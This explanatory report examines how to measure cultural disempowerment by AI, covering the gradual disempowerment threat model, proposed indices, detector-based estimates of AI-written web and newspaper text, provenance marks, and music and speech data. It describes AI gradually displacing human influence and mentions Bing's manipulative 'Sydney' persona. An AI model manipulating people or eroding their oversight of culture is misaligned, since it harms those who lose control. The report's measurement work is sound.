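# Measuring Cultural Disempowerment by AI

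## What Kulveit and co-authors asked to have measured

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps of AI adoption, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea and gave it its standard statement in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). A version for the machine learning conference ICML followed that year, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

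Kulveit and co-authors argue that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions have depended on people. Economies have needed workers, states have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture has needed people to carry it. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six co-authors, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. If AI does the work instead, institutions will no longer depend on people, and the co-authors expect people to lose much of their influence as a result.

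Cultural disempowerment is the part of this loss in which people become less able to steer which ideas, art, habits and values spread. Unlike unemployment, influence over culture has no official statistic, and Kulveit and co-authors asked for ways to measure it.

### Why culture might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. People copy stories, customs, beliefs and turns of phrase from one another, with changes, and some versions spread while others vanish. Until recently, culture could spread only through people. A song needed singers, and a religion needed believers who would teach it to their children. A practice that badly harmed the people who followed it therefore tended to die out, because they died, left, or lost ground to neighbours who didn't follow it.

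That is a weak check, since foot-binding lasted for centuries in China. The check removes only practices so destructive that no community can keep them up.

AI weakens the check because it can create culture, select it and pass it on. Earlier technologies did some of this, but a printing press still needed an author and a reader. A language model can write a story, a recommendation system can select it, and a second language model can summarise it for a third. People used to do each of these steps, and harm to them would have slowed the spread. Societies also learn to resist bad ideas, as they did with chain letters, but they learn slowly, and AI systems can produce and test new variants far faster than people can.

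Tom Davidson (2025) gives another version of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He credits the paper with the point that cultural evolution has stayed within limits that keep people economically productive, and so alive. On this reading, the need for human labour sets those limits, and they would fail when AI makes that labour obsolete, even if people still wrote every novel. Counting AI-written novels would then be the wrong way to look for the failure, and employment figures would be better.

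The early steps are ordinary cultural evolution theory, but the last step is a forecast, since most AI-made culture still has to please a human customer. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) offers one suggestive anecdote about culture passing between machines. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat drew out a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Transcripts appeared widely in newspapers and on social media, and researchers then found that models from other companies would readily take on a similar persona when prompted. Sahoo reads this as a strain of culture that spread through training data. But people did most of the visible spreading by eliciting the persona, writing about it and sharing the transcripts, and Sahoo does not trace any later model's behaviour to those transcripts.

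Sahoo's more useful contribution is a reason to take measurements at all. Culture shapes what people want, so when it shifts, the standard by which they would judge the shift can change too. They may therefore feel no loss and not complain, whereas people who lose their jobs know it. If so, waiting for public protest is a poor way to detect the problem.

### Two degrees of loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, human culture survives and people may even live well, but they can no longer shape the dominant culture. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures that persist inside societies built and run by others. Members of such a culture can keep their language and ceremonies but have little say over the schools, media and markets that affect everyone.

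Absolute disempowerment is worse. Culture develops in ways that harm the people living in it, and they can no longer correct its course. Duvenaud gave Wiblin an example of how this might happen. A small group of people live comfortably on an acre of land, having opted out of an economy that machines run. Over time the surrounding society comes to regard them as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital beings that it considers more deserving. The group could suffer without anyone attacking it, because the prevailing idea of what is fair has changed to its disadvantage.

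A falling human share of music or journalism would be evidence of relative loss, but it would provide almost no evidence about absolute loss, which concerns how people fare and whether they can still change course. Someone could also lose relative influence while gaining options in daily life, as a person with a capable AI assistant arguably does now.

### What the paper proposes to track

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people with how much comes mainly from AI. They want to know how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are. They also ask for evidence of changes in cultural transmission, the passing of words, ideas, styles and practices from one person or system to another.

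Those three describe the state of a society. Two other proposals concern the AI systems themselves. One is to test how strongly a system can influence people, which requires experiments. The other is to monitor systems after release, since a model's effect on opinions in a laboratory may differ from its effect across millions of ordinary conversations.

The paper leaves two hard questions open. The first is how an observer can tell AI that augments human influence from AI that displaces it, which people need to know to judge whether a rise in an indicator is good or bad. The second, which determines when to act, is at what level of any indicator people should worry, in particular because the change would be hard to reverse past that point.

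Even the first proposal on the list, the share of content, can yield several numbers for the same facts. Suppose a news site has an archive of 100,000 articles, all written by humans. In January it publishes 1,000 more, 500 of them written by AI. The AI-written articles make up 50% of the new articles and about 0.5% of all articles, and they account for 2% of the time readers spend on the site.

The flow is the content added in a period, and AI's share of it in January is 50%. The stock is everything that exists at a given time, and AI's share of that is 500 out of 101,000, or about 0.5%. Exposure is the share of what people read, hear or watch that is AI-made, which here is 2%. Depending on the measure, a journalist could truthfully report that AI writes half the site or hardly any of it.

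The three numbers also change differently over time. If the site continues at the same pace for a year, AI's share of the stock reaches 6,000 out of 112,000, or more than 5%. That is ten times its share in January, even though neither the editors nor the readers changed what they were doing.

The phrase "widely consumed" in the paper's proposal suggests exposure, which is the hardest of the three to measure. Anyone can download a sample of new web pages and estimate how many are AI-written, but usually only the company that runs a site has records of reading time. Exposure is also an imperfect measure of influence. The 2% figure would be the same if an algorithm had chosen which human-written articles reached readers, or if an editor had planned each AI-written article in detail.

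### Adoption is not disempowerment

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to many of the proposed metrics, using a hypothetical case in which every programmer lets AI write all of their code. The programmers may be getting more of what they want built than ever before, and plenty of people would call that a gain. A metric that counts AI use rises in the same way whether the use empowers people or disempowers them.

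The objection is correct, and it applies to the content shares above. Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that handing decisions to AI that faithfully follows human wishes could increase human control. Kulveit and colleagues' reply is that many individually sensible delegations may add up to a society that no longer depends on anyone's wishes. But that reply concerns the combined delegations and where they lead, so it doesn't justify using a count of AI use to measure the influence people have lost today.

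*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and other social science on how people use AI in a given field, and it lists several signs to look for.

One sign is control over the result. Reinforcement learning theory has a formal quantity called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do, on average, across many goals it might have. A person with more POWER can bring about more of the outcomes they might want. But according to the post, someone given a remote control for the universe with no labels on the buttons has not gained much, so a second sign is whether people can predict what the system will do.

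The post gives the example of an artist, who is empowered if they can realise a particular vision for a piece. On this account, prompting a current image generator is closer to curation, because the person looks through the results and keeps the best. The artist can choose from a far larger set of possible pictures but may be less able to make the one they have in mind.

A commenter replied with the example of the piano, a technology that stands between the musician and the sound but is deeply empowering, because it lets people compose music they could hardly work out with the voice alone. Writing sound waves directly in a programming language can in principle produce any sound, but it doesn't empower musicians in the same way because it lacks an interface that suits human hands and ears. On this view, whether a technology empowers people depends on whether they can form an intention and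 carry it through, rather than on whether a machine is involved or on the range of things it can make.

Researchers could test this by asking artists to describe a piece before starting it, assigning some to work with AI and some without, and having judges compare the finished pieces with the descriptions. A detector run on the finished pictures could not measure this, because the files don't record what the artist originally intended.

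The third sign is people's own reports that they feel disempowered. These reports are cheap to collect and worth having because they can reveal the losses people notice, but Sahoo argues that cultural loss makes itself hard to notice. If AI has changed what people want, they may sincerely report that all is well.

The last sign is approval without real review, where a person signs off on whatever the AI decides. The post proposes testing for this by slipping in examples the reviewer should flag and seeing whether the reviewer does. For culture, the reviewer might be a newspaper editor or a playlist curator. Another commenter thought such tests would catch a lot but miss failures caused by the institution. A reviewer may spot the problem but stay silent for fear of liability, or report it to managers who respond too slowly.

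### Attempts to organise the measuring

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had run into a similar problem when it brought together sixteen investigators and researchers to work out how to measure the changes generative AI causes in the information people receive. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) published the outcome in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* on 9 January, a few weeks before the disempowerment paper appeared. They reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI and found only nine that claimed to measure impact, all of them one-off laboratory experiments on narrow topics.

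Workshop participants settled on four questions for any serious study. What method can reliably show that content is AI-generated? What is the baseline for comparison? Is the system under study fairly controlled, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else influences the system, and how can a study account for it?

Culture does badly on all four. It is very sprawling, it has few good baselines, and television, migration and social media were already changing it before chatbots arrived. Lai and colleagues recommend narrow questions about specific, observable changes. Their seven scenarios follow that advice and include scams, elections and court evidence. None concerns culture in the broad sense, and the workshop produced a good checklist but no measurements.

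In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (May 2025), Raymond Douglas, the second author of the disempowerment paper, described the work that was still missing. Researchers need to choose indicators, forecast them, and build a portfolio that allows for important things nobody can measure well. They also need to keep the indicators useful once people start trying to score well on them, since a company can meet a quota for "human-made" content by hiring people to click approve. Douglas called this the project he most wished he could do, but said he was making no effort to do it.

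Others have started this work. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard that gathers existing indicators of AI's role in economic, cultural and social systems, alongside recent news. Any faults in the original counts carry over to the dashboard. Duvenaud told Wiblin about a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing.

Sahoo proposed the most detailed design so far in June 2026, separating three mechanisms. In production displacement, AI makes the stories, images and music. In selection displacement, AI selects which of them reach people. In participation displacement, AI replaces the friends, mentors and opponents with whom people work out what they value. Sahoo's proposed Cultural Human Influence Index scores each mechanism from 0 to 1, adds a fourth score for diversity, and takes a weighted average.

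The production score is $\pi_p = 1 - \sum_d \alpha_d A_d$, where $A_d$ is AI's share of the attention people give to a cultural domain $d$, such as music, and $\alpha_d$ is that domain's weight. This score measures exposure, so the invented news site scores 0.98. The selection score is the share of curation decisions under meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's reach. If 90% of the site's reach comes from a front page that an algorithm arranges and nobody overrides, and 10% from a newsletter that an editor compiles, the selection score is 0.10. Measuring the two mechanisms separately is useful because a count of AI-written articles would not show how little human oversight the site's curation has.

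The other two scores are less reliable. Participation is the time people spend socially with other people, divided by that time plus the time they spend with AI. Three hours with friends for every hour with a chatbot gives 0.75. But someone who cuts back to one evening a year with friends and never uses a chatbot still scores 1. The diversity score divides the variety of AI output by the variety of human output, up to a maximum of 1, so it can rise because human culture has become more uniform. Sahoo, who wants regulators to enforce a minimum diversity score, notes this and says the minimum would then need recalibrating. Averaging the scores hides much of what they show separately. With a diversity score of 0.90 and equal weights, these invented figures average 0.68, and a reader couldn't tell from that number that an algorithm runs the front page.

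The proposal consists of formulas, with no data yet, but it partly addresses the two questions that Kulveit and colleagues left open. On thresholds, Sahoo would have citizens' assemblies decide how large a yearly fall in any score should trigger a review, which makes the danger level a political choice. On augmentation and displacement, the selection score comes closest to an answer, since it counts human oversight only where people have the authority to override the algorithm and the record shows that they use it. The production score doesn't account for how much control people have, so an artist who directs every detail of an AI-generated film could lower it as much as a content farm with the same audience. Sahoo also concedes that a community's index might fall because it freely chose more AI in its culture, and calls this a tension without a clean resolution.

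## Samples of web text and provenance marks

Sahoo's production score and the first indicator on Kulveit and colleagues' list both require an estimate of how much content comes from AI. For web text, researchers download a sample of pages and run them through an AI detector, a program that estimates from the text itself whether AI produced it. The share of pages the detector flags can differ a lot from the prevalence, the share that contains AI-generated or AI-edited text, because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text.

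### From flags to an estimate

Sensitivity is the share of AI pages that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. If $p$ is the true share of AI pages, the flagged share $f$ consists of the AI pages the detector catches plus the human pages it flags by mistake:

$$f = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

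$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a sample and has a specificity of 99%. If its sensitivity is 70%, the true share of AI text is about 13%. If its sensitivity is only 40%, the true share is about 23%. Errors on human text also matter, especially while AI text is rare. At 70% sensitivity, lowering the specificity to 95% reduces the estimate to about 8%, and lowering it to 90% reduces the estimate to zero, because false positives alone would account for all the flags.

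### An estimate for the crawlable web

The most thorough attempt to apply such a correction is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives public web pages. The researchers sampled extra pages from the most linked-to sites to have enough to study, then reweighted the results to match the whole archive. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, 58% of those Common Crawl captured.

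The study tested five detectors and used two. Open Pangram, a free model from the detection company Pangram, was trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text, and it scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages containing English because it detected just 15% of AI text in other languages.

Visokay and colleagues estimated specificity using the 30 snapshots from before 2022. AI wrote very little of the web then, so they could treat nearly every flag on those pages as a mistake. They had set the detectors to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection, but Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old pages in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. As a check, they ran Pangram's stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of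 them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a list of web pages known to be AI-written, so the researchers used labelled test collections. Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of English AI text, depending on the collection, but only 36% of AI text in other languages.

A Bayesian model then combined all this to estimate the prevalence and the detectors' error rates together. It treated each page's true status as unknown and the detectors as imperfect measures of it. Prevalence could vary with a page's language, length, domain ending and position in the web's link network. The error rates could shift once after 2021, since newer AI systems write differently from older ones.

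In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year afterward.

AI text is more common in English, at 32.8% of English-only pages compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The second figure is less certain, and ranged from about 13% to 18% as the researchers varied their assumptions.

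AI text was also less common on central sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site highly when many other high-scoring sites link to it. The share was 11.6% in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon. The two least central tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but this pattern suggests that a count of pages overstates how much AI text people come across.

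The credible interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. After 2021, a rise in flags can mean that there is more AI text or that the detector is wrongly flagging more human text, as it might if people picked up AI's phrasing. The data can't fully separate these two explanations. Most versions of the model gave estimates between 22% and 24%. But in a pilot on a smaller sample, the researchers let specificity drift gradually instead of shifting once, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, with a decline late in the series. That version fitted the pilot data about as well. So the level, and to some extent the acceleration, depends on an assumption about the detector.

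The second detector, Binoculars, doesn't help much. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, and according to the fitted model, it is hardly better than guessing, so in practice the estimate depends on Open Pangram.

### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and the same free detector. The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots and flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026, less than a third of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages a month later.

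Error correction explains little of the gap between 10% and 32.8%, even though Pew reported the flagged share uncorrected. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, which puts its specificity near 99%. With the 72% sensitivity that Visokay and colleagues measured on one large test collection, the correction formula raises Pew's 10% to just under 13%. Reaching 32.8% would require a sensitivity of about 28%. The error rates that Visokay and colleagues fitted for English pages imply a sensitivity above 90%, so Open Pangram must have flagged roughly 30% of their English-only pages before correction.

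A bigger cause of the difference is that the teams counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out the 42% of captures with too little main text, while Pew Research Center's methodology mentions no minimum length. If none of those short pages contained AI text, the 32.8% found among eligible pages would fall to 19% of all English-only pages, or about 16% if pages that mix English with another language are included. Visokay and colleagues make a similar comparison and get a range of 13% to 19%. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's figure, but Pew's 10% is below it.

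Differences in the detection threshold and in the text analyzed could account for the rest. Pew flagged any page that scored at least 0.2 on the detector's scale from 0 to 1, a threshold it chose to match Pangram's commercial product. Visokay and colleagues don't publish their threshold, but it was probably looser, since it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only human pages, or about 3% after weighting each tier by its share of pages, against Pew's 1%. They also stripped out menus and other boilerplate before running the detector, whereas Pew used the whole body text, where boilerplate may dilute the signs of AI. Sampling is a less likely cause, because both teams drew pages at random and Visokay and colleagues reweighted theirs.

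The published methods don't show how much each difference contributes. Researchers could find out with little work by running both procedures on the same few thousand pages. Until then, "a tenth" and "a third" are both defensible answers to slightly different questions about English pages.

The studies agree much better on where AI text is. These are the percentages of pages by domain ending:

| Domain ending | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026, all languages, corrected | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 samples, English, uncorrected |
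|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| .org | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| .edu | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| .gov | 5.8 | 0.8 |

### New pages and all pages

Both of those studies measure the accumulated stock of web text, much of which is older than ChatGPT. Figures for newer text are higher. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a usable date.

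In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025 it classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew cites this as agreeing with its own 35%, but the match is partly luck, because Pew's figure covers pages from nearly four years, while Dolezal and colleagues' covers only the newest sites as of a year earlier.

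Dolezal and colleagues also examined the text's content and style, which bear more directly on culture than the amount of AI text does. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the texts in pairs. AI sites were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were, and months with more AI text had less variety overall. They found no significant evidence that writing style was becoming more uniform or that factual errors were increasing, although most of the US adults they surveyed believed both. The similarity might partly reflect who uses AI. If businesses use it mainly for marketing pages, those pages would resemble one another even if people had written them.

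Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that the share of new articles that are mainly AI-generated has stopped growing. Graphite, a marketing agency, took 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three companies' detectors. The share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. Visokay and colleagues find the fastest growth in that same period.

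These results are compatible because, as with the invented news site, a constant AI share of new articles keeps raising AI's share of all articles until the two shares are equal.

The acceleration is harder to explain this way. If people keep publishing at a steady pace and half of what they publish is AI-written, AI's share of all pages should approach 50% more and more slowly. For that growth to speed up, people would have to be adding or replacing pages faster, or using AI for more of the pages that Graphite excludes, such as shop and small-business pages. A detector that has become more prone to false alarms would produce the same pattern.

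### Newspapers

The web includes shops, clubs and spam, and much of it has little to do with culture. Newspapers are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues had in mind. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. A commercial Pangram detector labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in total.

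False alarms can explain very little of this. The same detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022.

AI use varied by newspaper size, owner and language. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was above 15% for some owners and below 1% for others. Articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, had a rate of 31%, compared with 8% for English articles. This is the reverse of the pattern across the web, and suggests that small bilingual newsrooms rely on AI, perhaps for translation.

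Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at 28%. A weather report leaves its writer few choices, so people lose little influence over culture when it is automated. Automating opinion pieces matters more because they exist to change minds. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 showed AI use, against 0.7% of other articles. Most of the writers were guests, including senators and Nobel laureates. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were labeled as a mix of human and AI writing, and Russell and colleagues point out that this label can't show what the AI did. A senator who dictates an argument and has AI tidy the prose keeps control of the argument, but may not if AI supplies it.

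The detector can also miss AI's contribution. It classed an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* as human-written, although the article contained a quotation that AI had apparently written for the person quoted.

Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI.

Nearly all the figures so far depend on detectors from one company, Pangram, which employs some of the researchers who wrote the newspaper audit. If Pangram's detectors share a blind spot, it affects every study that uses them, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Graphite's results reduce this concern somewhat, because detectors from two other companies showed a similar trend.

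### Recording origin instead of inferring it

Error correction works on large samples but not on a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged almost all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. A detector can't settle the matter, but a record made while the story was being written might.

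A provenance mark is a record of where content came from, attached to the content or embedded in it at creation. The main standard for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include news organisations, AI developers and social media platforms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any AI involvement. The signature is cryptographic, so software can detect later changes to the statements. Leica, Adobe and several makers of image generators have built the standard into their products.

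A valid signature shows that the record is intact, but the record could still be false. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA was never meant to determine authenticity and criticises promotional material that suggests otherwise.

A watermark is a signal inside the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, slightly changes an image's pixels or a language model's choice of words, leaving a pattern that companion software can detect but people normally don't notice. Platforms can read either kind of mark and show users a label.

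Platforms often fail to label AI-made content. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five large platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of the items. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Labelling also varied with the tool used to make the item. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a summary by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI.

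Labels work like a detector that seldom flags human work but misses most AI work. In principle, the same correction applies, which is to divide the labeled share by the fraction of AI work that gets labeled. If 3% of the images in a feed carry labels and the platform labels 67% of AI images, then AI made about 4.5% of the images. At Instagram's rate of 14%, the same 3% would imply 21%. Because the rate varies this much between platforms and tools, nobody can yet turn a count of labels into a useful estimate.

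A missing mark does not show that a person made something. For example, if 20 of 100 images are AI-made, and 6 of those 20 carry a mark but no human-made image does, then 14 of the 94 unmarked images are AI-made. Learning that an image has no mark therefore lowers the chance that AI made it only from 20% to about 15%.

If cameras and editing software also marked 72 of the 80 human images, only 22 images would be unmarked, and 14 of those, or 64%, would be AI-made. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing C2PA record could count as grounds for suspicion only if marking were universal and hosts across the web preserved and read the records. The web is a long way from this because the standard is voluntary and files often lose their records in ordinary use.

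Researchers could still use provenance marks to learn how a picture was made, which detectors can't show. A manifest can list the steps in making it, so researchers could distinguish a photograph retouched with AI from an image that AI generated outright. The manifest would not record what the artist intended, but it comes closer to measuring human control than a score computed from the finished file.

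The EU's AI Act of 2024 may make marks more common. It requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, originally from 2 August 2026. The requirement doesn't cover AI that only assists with standard editing, so even with full compliance, some of the AI-edited text that the web studies count would be unmarked. The Act also requires those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception is meant for real human control, but an editor who approves AI articles at a glance might also try to claim it.

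## What people consume and what they imitate

Detectors and provenance marks help researchers estimate how much AI-made content exists, but not how much of it people read, watch or play. For the open web, researchers have to use links between sites in place of records of what people read.

### Weighting web pages by links

A site's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Visokay and colleagues define an estimate that weights pages by PageRank, as a proxy for exposure, but report only the version that counts every page equally.

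Their most and least central tiers, where AI text appears on 11.6% and 27.5% of pages, give an idea of how much the weighting could matter. The most central tier has 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of the PageRank, while the least central has 38.0% of the pages and 21.3% of the PageRank. Averaging these two tiers alone gives:

$$\text{by pages: } \frac{4.2 \times 11.6 + 38.0 \times 27.5}{4.2 + 38.0} \approx 26\%$$

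$$\text{by PageRank: } \frac{30.2 \times 11.6 + 21.3 \times 27.5}{30.2 + 21.3} \approx 18\%$$

The PageRank-weighted share of AI text across all six tiers should be between 16% and 21%, because the share rises steadily from tier to tier and is 13.2% in the second. The equal-count estimate is 23.6%. The weighted figure is approximate because the PageRank weights are averages over snapshots from 2019 to 2026, whereas the AI shares are for August 2026.

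PageRank also measures links rather than readership. WordPress.org scores highly partly because many sites built with its software link back to it, and real readers arrive from search engines and social media feeds instead of clicking links at random. The archive also leaves out apps and pages behind logins, including much of social media. So the calculation gives only a rough idea of how much a page count might overstate the AI text that people come across.

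### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Music has better records. Deezer, a French streaming service, has run an AI detector on new uploads since January 2025, and it also has data on what its users play. The figures below come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), an announcement the company later updated, and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

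| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | about 44% |
| July 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% at the June peak |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

By these numbers, Deezer received about 90,000 non-AI tracks a day in January 2025 and about 95,000 in April 2026. AI's share of uploads grew because people added AI tracks to the usual supply, and there is no sign here that musicians uploaded less.

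People still listen to little fully AI-generated music. It accounts for 1% to 3% of streams, and most AI tracks are never played. Many of the plays come from bots that uploaders use to collect royalties. According to Wendel, up to 85% of AI streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the other 15% came from real listeners, those plays made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. A background note in Deezer's April announcement gives a fraud figure of up to 70%, which would leave 0.3% to 0.9%. Since both fraud figures are maximums, the human share could be somewhat higher.

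Deezer credits its own policy for the low listening figures. The company removes the AI tracks it detects from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners are unlikely to come across one without looking for it. By August 2026 it had done this with more than 42 million tracks. The figures may not hold for a service that recommends AI music as freely as other music.

There is some evidence that demand for AI music is weak. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, an NPR report from 2026, describes a survey by the entertainment data company Luminate in which net interest in AI music fell from -13% in May 2025 to -20% that November. A negative figure means that more people are uncomfortable with AI music than comfortable with it.

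Deezer also has a commercial interest in the upload figures, because it has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and companies worried about AI uploads are more likely to buy it. Deezer says the detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. If that is right, detector error hardly affects the totals.

The definition of AI music matters more. Deezer counts only fully generated tracks, so a song with an AI backing track and a human singer normally counts as human. The AI label can also cover human work. The Mississippi poet Telisha Jones writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer that has appeared on the Billboard charts, and uses the music generator Suno to turn them into R&B songs. A detector trained to recognise Suno's audio would probably flag the tracks, even though a person wrote the lyrics and decided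 what to release.

Deezer's uploads and streams still illustrate why Sahoo separated production from selection. AI generates about half of the tracks uploaded to Deezer, but the company's decision not to promote them probably limited listeners' exposure more than any change in supply did.

### What is already in people's libraries

Deezer can scan the saved music that people bring when they switch from another service, which gives a glimpse of listening on services with other policies. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In an eight-country survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer, 74% of 6,672 streaming users thought they had none.

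The two figures describe different people, so comparing them doesn't properly measure the gap Deezer presents between what listeners believe and what is true. The new subscribers had all just changed service, while the survey covered streaming users in general. Deezer could measure the gap by asking new subscribers what they think is in their libraries before scanning those libraries.

The finding that 57% of libraries contain at least one AI track is also compatible with AI music being a tiny part of what these people play. If every library held 1,000 tracks and AI tracks were spread among them at random, only about one track in 1,200 would have to be AI-made to produce that figure.

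Many listeners may not know, though. In the previous year's survey, 97% of people failed to tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. In 2026, 80% of the 9,000 respondents wanted labels on both fully generated and AI-assisted music. Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from a user's search results. The number of people who turn it on would be a useful measure of what listeners choose when they know which music is AI-generated.

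### AI's words in human speech

Exposure figures don't show whether people pick up anything from what they see and hear, so Kulveit and colleagues wanted evidence of changes in cultural transmission. Vocabulary is one of the easier things to trace, because early versions of ChatGPT heavily overused certain words, most famously "delve".

If "delve" becomes more common in writing, that may mean only that people are pasting in AI text. Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people are imitating AI. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that the word also became more common in academic talks on YouTube, but academics often prepare their talks in writing. The current version of the study therefore concentrates on podcasts, up to April 2026.

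To identify words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, the researchers had GPT models edit texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release, and recorded which words became more common. To find spontaneous conversation, they then kept podcast episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and ran a classifier trained on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and corrections. This left 824,634 episodes.

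The comparison is a synthetic control, an estimate of how often people would have said a word if ChatGPT had never appeared. The control for "delve" is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, chosen to match how often people said "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the gap between the use of "delve" and its control after the release.

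In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The gap was 32% in education and 31% in business, though the education result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sports podcasts showed a slight decline. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls and 8 became less common.

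AI-written scripts could still explain part of this. The classifier matched human ratings about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes will have got through. If a tenth of the episodes were really scripted, the share of scripted episodes containing "delve" would have to be more than five times the share of the others to produce the whole 44%. Early GPT models overused the word enough to make that conceivable, but only if people had used AI for a substantial share of those scripts by early 2024. The filter also can't exclude hosts who ask ChatGPT for interview questions and then repeat its wording in conversation.

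Another possibility is that these words were already becoming fashionable and ChatGPT merely picked up the trend. Yakura and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough that the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT appeared. They found no comparable acceleration in the words' use.

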